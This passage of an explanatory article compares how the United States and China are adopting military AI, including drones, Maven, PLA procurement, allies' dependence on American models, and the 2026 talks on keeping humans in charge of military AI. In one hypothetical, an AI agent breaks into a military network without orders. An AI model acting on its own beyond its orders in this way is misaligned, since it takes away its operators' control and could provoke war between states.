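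The Pentagon's record with cheap drones is a reason for caution. In August 2023 it launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of attritable systems within two years. By the deadline, it had reportedly received hundreds. Its next programme aimed to buy more than 300,000 small drones over about two years. Ukraine planned to buy 9 million in 2026, or about 300,000 every 12 days.

Richard Danzig's image of a diner at a feast with his jaw wired shut describes this problem well. The United States has the best models, but a headquarters can use them only if it has clean data, secure networks and officers who know when not to trust the answers. Other officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed agreed that integrating AI into doctrine and decisions would be decisive. One thought leaders had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral belief" in it, which only direct experience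 could provide. The paper recommends giving commanders places to experiment safely with the technology, much as the American navy did with carriers. The school in Minab shows what can happen when staff trust a system before they understand what it does not check.

### "Intelligentised warfare"

Chinese strategists describe three stages of military modernisation. Mechanisation gives an army engines and armour, informatisation connects it with sensors and networks, and intelligentisation adds AI throughout. In intelligentised warfare, swarms of uncrewed systems would fight alongside people, and software would find the weak points in the enemy's network and recommend how to attack them. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before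 its adversaries.

Purchase records give a better idea of what the PLA is doing than its theory does. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Many of the contracts were for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and predictive maintenance, which the Pentagon was also buying. In some later procurement notices, the PLA sought systems built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at a university in Xi'an claimed such a system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Like the American exercise figures for Maven, this claim gives a speed without showing whether the assessments were right.

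China displayed uncrewed fighters, large underwater drones and robotic ground vehicles at its September 2025 military parade. The parade showed that China can build at least a few of each, but a parade cannot show whether the aircraft fly without a remote pilot, whether a unit has trained with them, or whether they work under jamming.

Chinese officers and engineers are often less confident about their country's military AI than its parades suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews 64 Chinese journal articles from 2017 to 2022. The writers complained about poor military data, vulnerable networks, weak testing, and AI that commanders could not understand or trust. Many thought the United States was ahead. Some may have been arguing for bigger budgets, and American officers write similar articles. The PLA's own newspapers have also for years used the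 slogan "five incapables" to criticise officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises.

AI might appeal to Chinese leaders because it could compensate for such officers. But it may also make the problem worse, since an officer who cannot judge a situation will struggle to notice when the software is wrong about it. China has not fought a major war since 1979. In January 2026 it put Zhang Youxia, its most senior general, under investigation, after several years of purges had removed many other commanders. Officers who fear for their positions are unlikely to report that an expensive new system doesn't work.

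| Evidence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | "AI-first" strategy, Autonomous Warfare Command | Intelligentised warfare |
| Displays and claims | Exercise figures for Maven | Parade of 2025, planning claims from Xi'an |
| Purchases | Maven, GenAI.mil, small drones | Thousands of AI-related notices |
| Wide use in the field | More than 20,000 Maven users | No reliable public figure |
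| Use in a major war | Iran, 2026 | None |

The gaps in China's record partly reflect secrecy. The United States also gained its experience against an enemy with little air defence, and its databases on Chinese targets may contain undiscovered errors. Still, it has found some of its mistakes in war, an opportunity the PLA has not had. A war over Taiwan would take place close to China's factories and bases, and would require the PLA to perform a much narrower range of tasks than the American armed forces attempt worldwide. The PLA might adopt AI well for such a war because it has rehearsed for it for decades.

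### Allies and middle powers

Most other states will have to get their frontier AI from the United States or China. South Korea released five notable models in 2025, and Britain, France and Canada one each, by Stanford HAI's count. Stanford HAI also finds that more governments are pursuing "sovereign AI", meaning their own models, data and computing. Segal doubts that most can achieve it. He thinks these countries may never catch up if the best models continue to need enormous amounts of power and money and can help build their successors.

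An ally can get a good system quickly by buying American AI, as NATO did when it bought a version of Maven in 2025. But the buyer also accepts that an American company or the US government could change the terms. New speed limits on SpaceX's satellite service, for example, disrupted Ukraine's interceptors. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing during a dispute over taxes or regulation. He adds that if Washington politicises its relations with AI companies, its partners may trust American technology less. American companies also depend on foreign suppliers, since they cannot at present replace Taiwan's chip factories or ASML's machines.

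AI may also make it harder for allies to fight together. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, in *Policy Roundtable*, point out that armed forces which adopt AI at different speeds may become less able to share data and orders. Governments are reluctant to share sensitive training data even with allies. The roundtable also cites surveys in which 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. An alliance could end up with some members using these weapons and others refusing to take part. The surveys date from about 2020 or earlier, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so opinion may have shifted. Horowitz and colleagues want common standards for labelling and formatting data, similar to those that make NATO radios compatible.

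Cheap systems offer middle powers a different route. In Horowitz's terms, a guided drone costs little and requires only modest reorganisation, so it should spread to many countries and give none of them a long advantage. That is roughly what has happened. Turkey sold its TB2 drone to more than thirty countries, and Azerbaijan used it to destroy much of Armenia's armour in 2020. Iran supplied Russia with the design for its main long-range attack drone, and used drones and mines to keep most ships out of the Strait of Hormuz. None of these states leads in AI. They mostly gained the power to hurt a stronger country or beat an unprepared neighbour.

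Using a frontier model for weapons research, by contrast, would be very expensive and require an organisation that few governments have. AI may therefore concentrate some kinds of power in the United States and China while giving many other countries a better means of resisting them. Open-weight models complicate this division, because a middle power can download a model with most of the frontier's ability a few months later and pay only for the computers to run it.

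### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference between them is that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November.

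The channel would be useful if an AI agent broke into a military network without orders. The state that owned the agent could explain this before the other state concluded that an attack had begun. The other state might not believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered the intrusion would say the same thing. A channel like this works better if the two sides have already exchanged information about how they test and control their systems. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that he expected such exchanges, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

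Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This appears to go further than the understanding of November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that the new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The nearest Chinese equivalent is Xi's remark that AI should always remain under human control, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He did not mention weapons in that passage.

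The two halves of Bessent's description also set different limits. If humans must take part in any military decision, a drone that finishes its attack after losing contact with its pilot might break the agreement, unless choosing the target beforehand counts as taking part. If humans must take part only in major actions, using a drone swarm might comply if a general had ordered the operation. A staff officer who approves hundreds of Maven's targets a day would formally satisfy either version. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

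Monitoring would be difficult even with goodwill. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that needs a person's approval looks like one that doesn't, and an engineer can turn the first into the second with a software update. An agreement like this is more likely to last if each side sees autonomy as a danger to itself. Both have some reason to see it that way, since neither wants its own machines to start a war.

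Neither leader has linked this to slowing down. At the same summit Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Frudd quotes him as telling reporters the next day, at the press conference where he announced "joint guardrails", that "whoever wins SI wins". The two presidents planned to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
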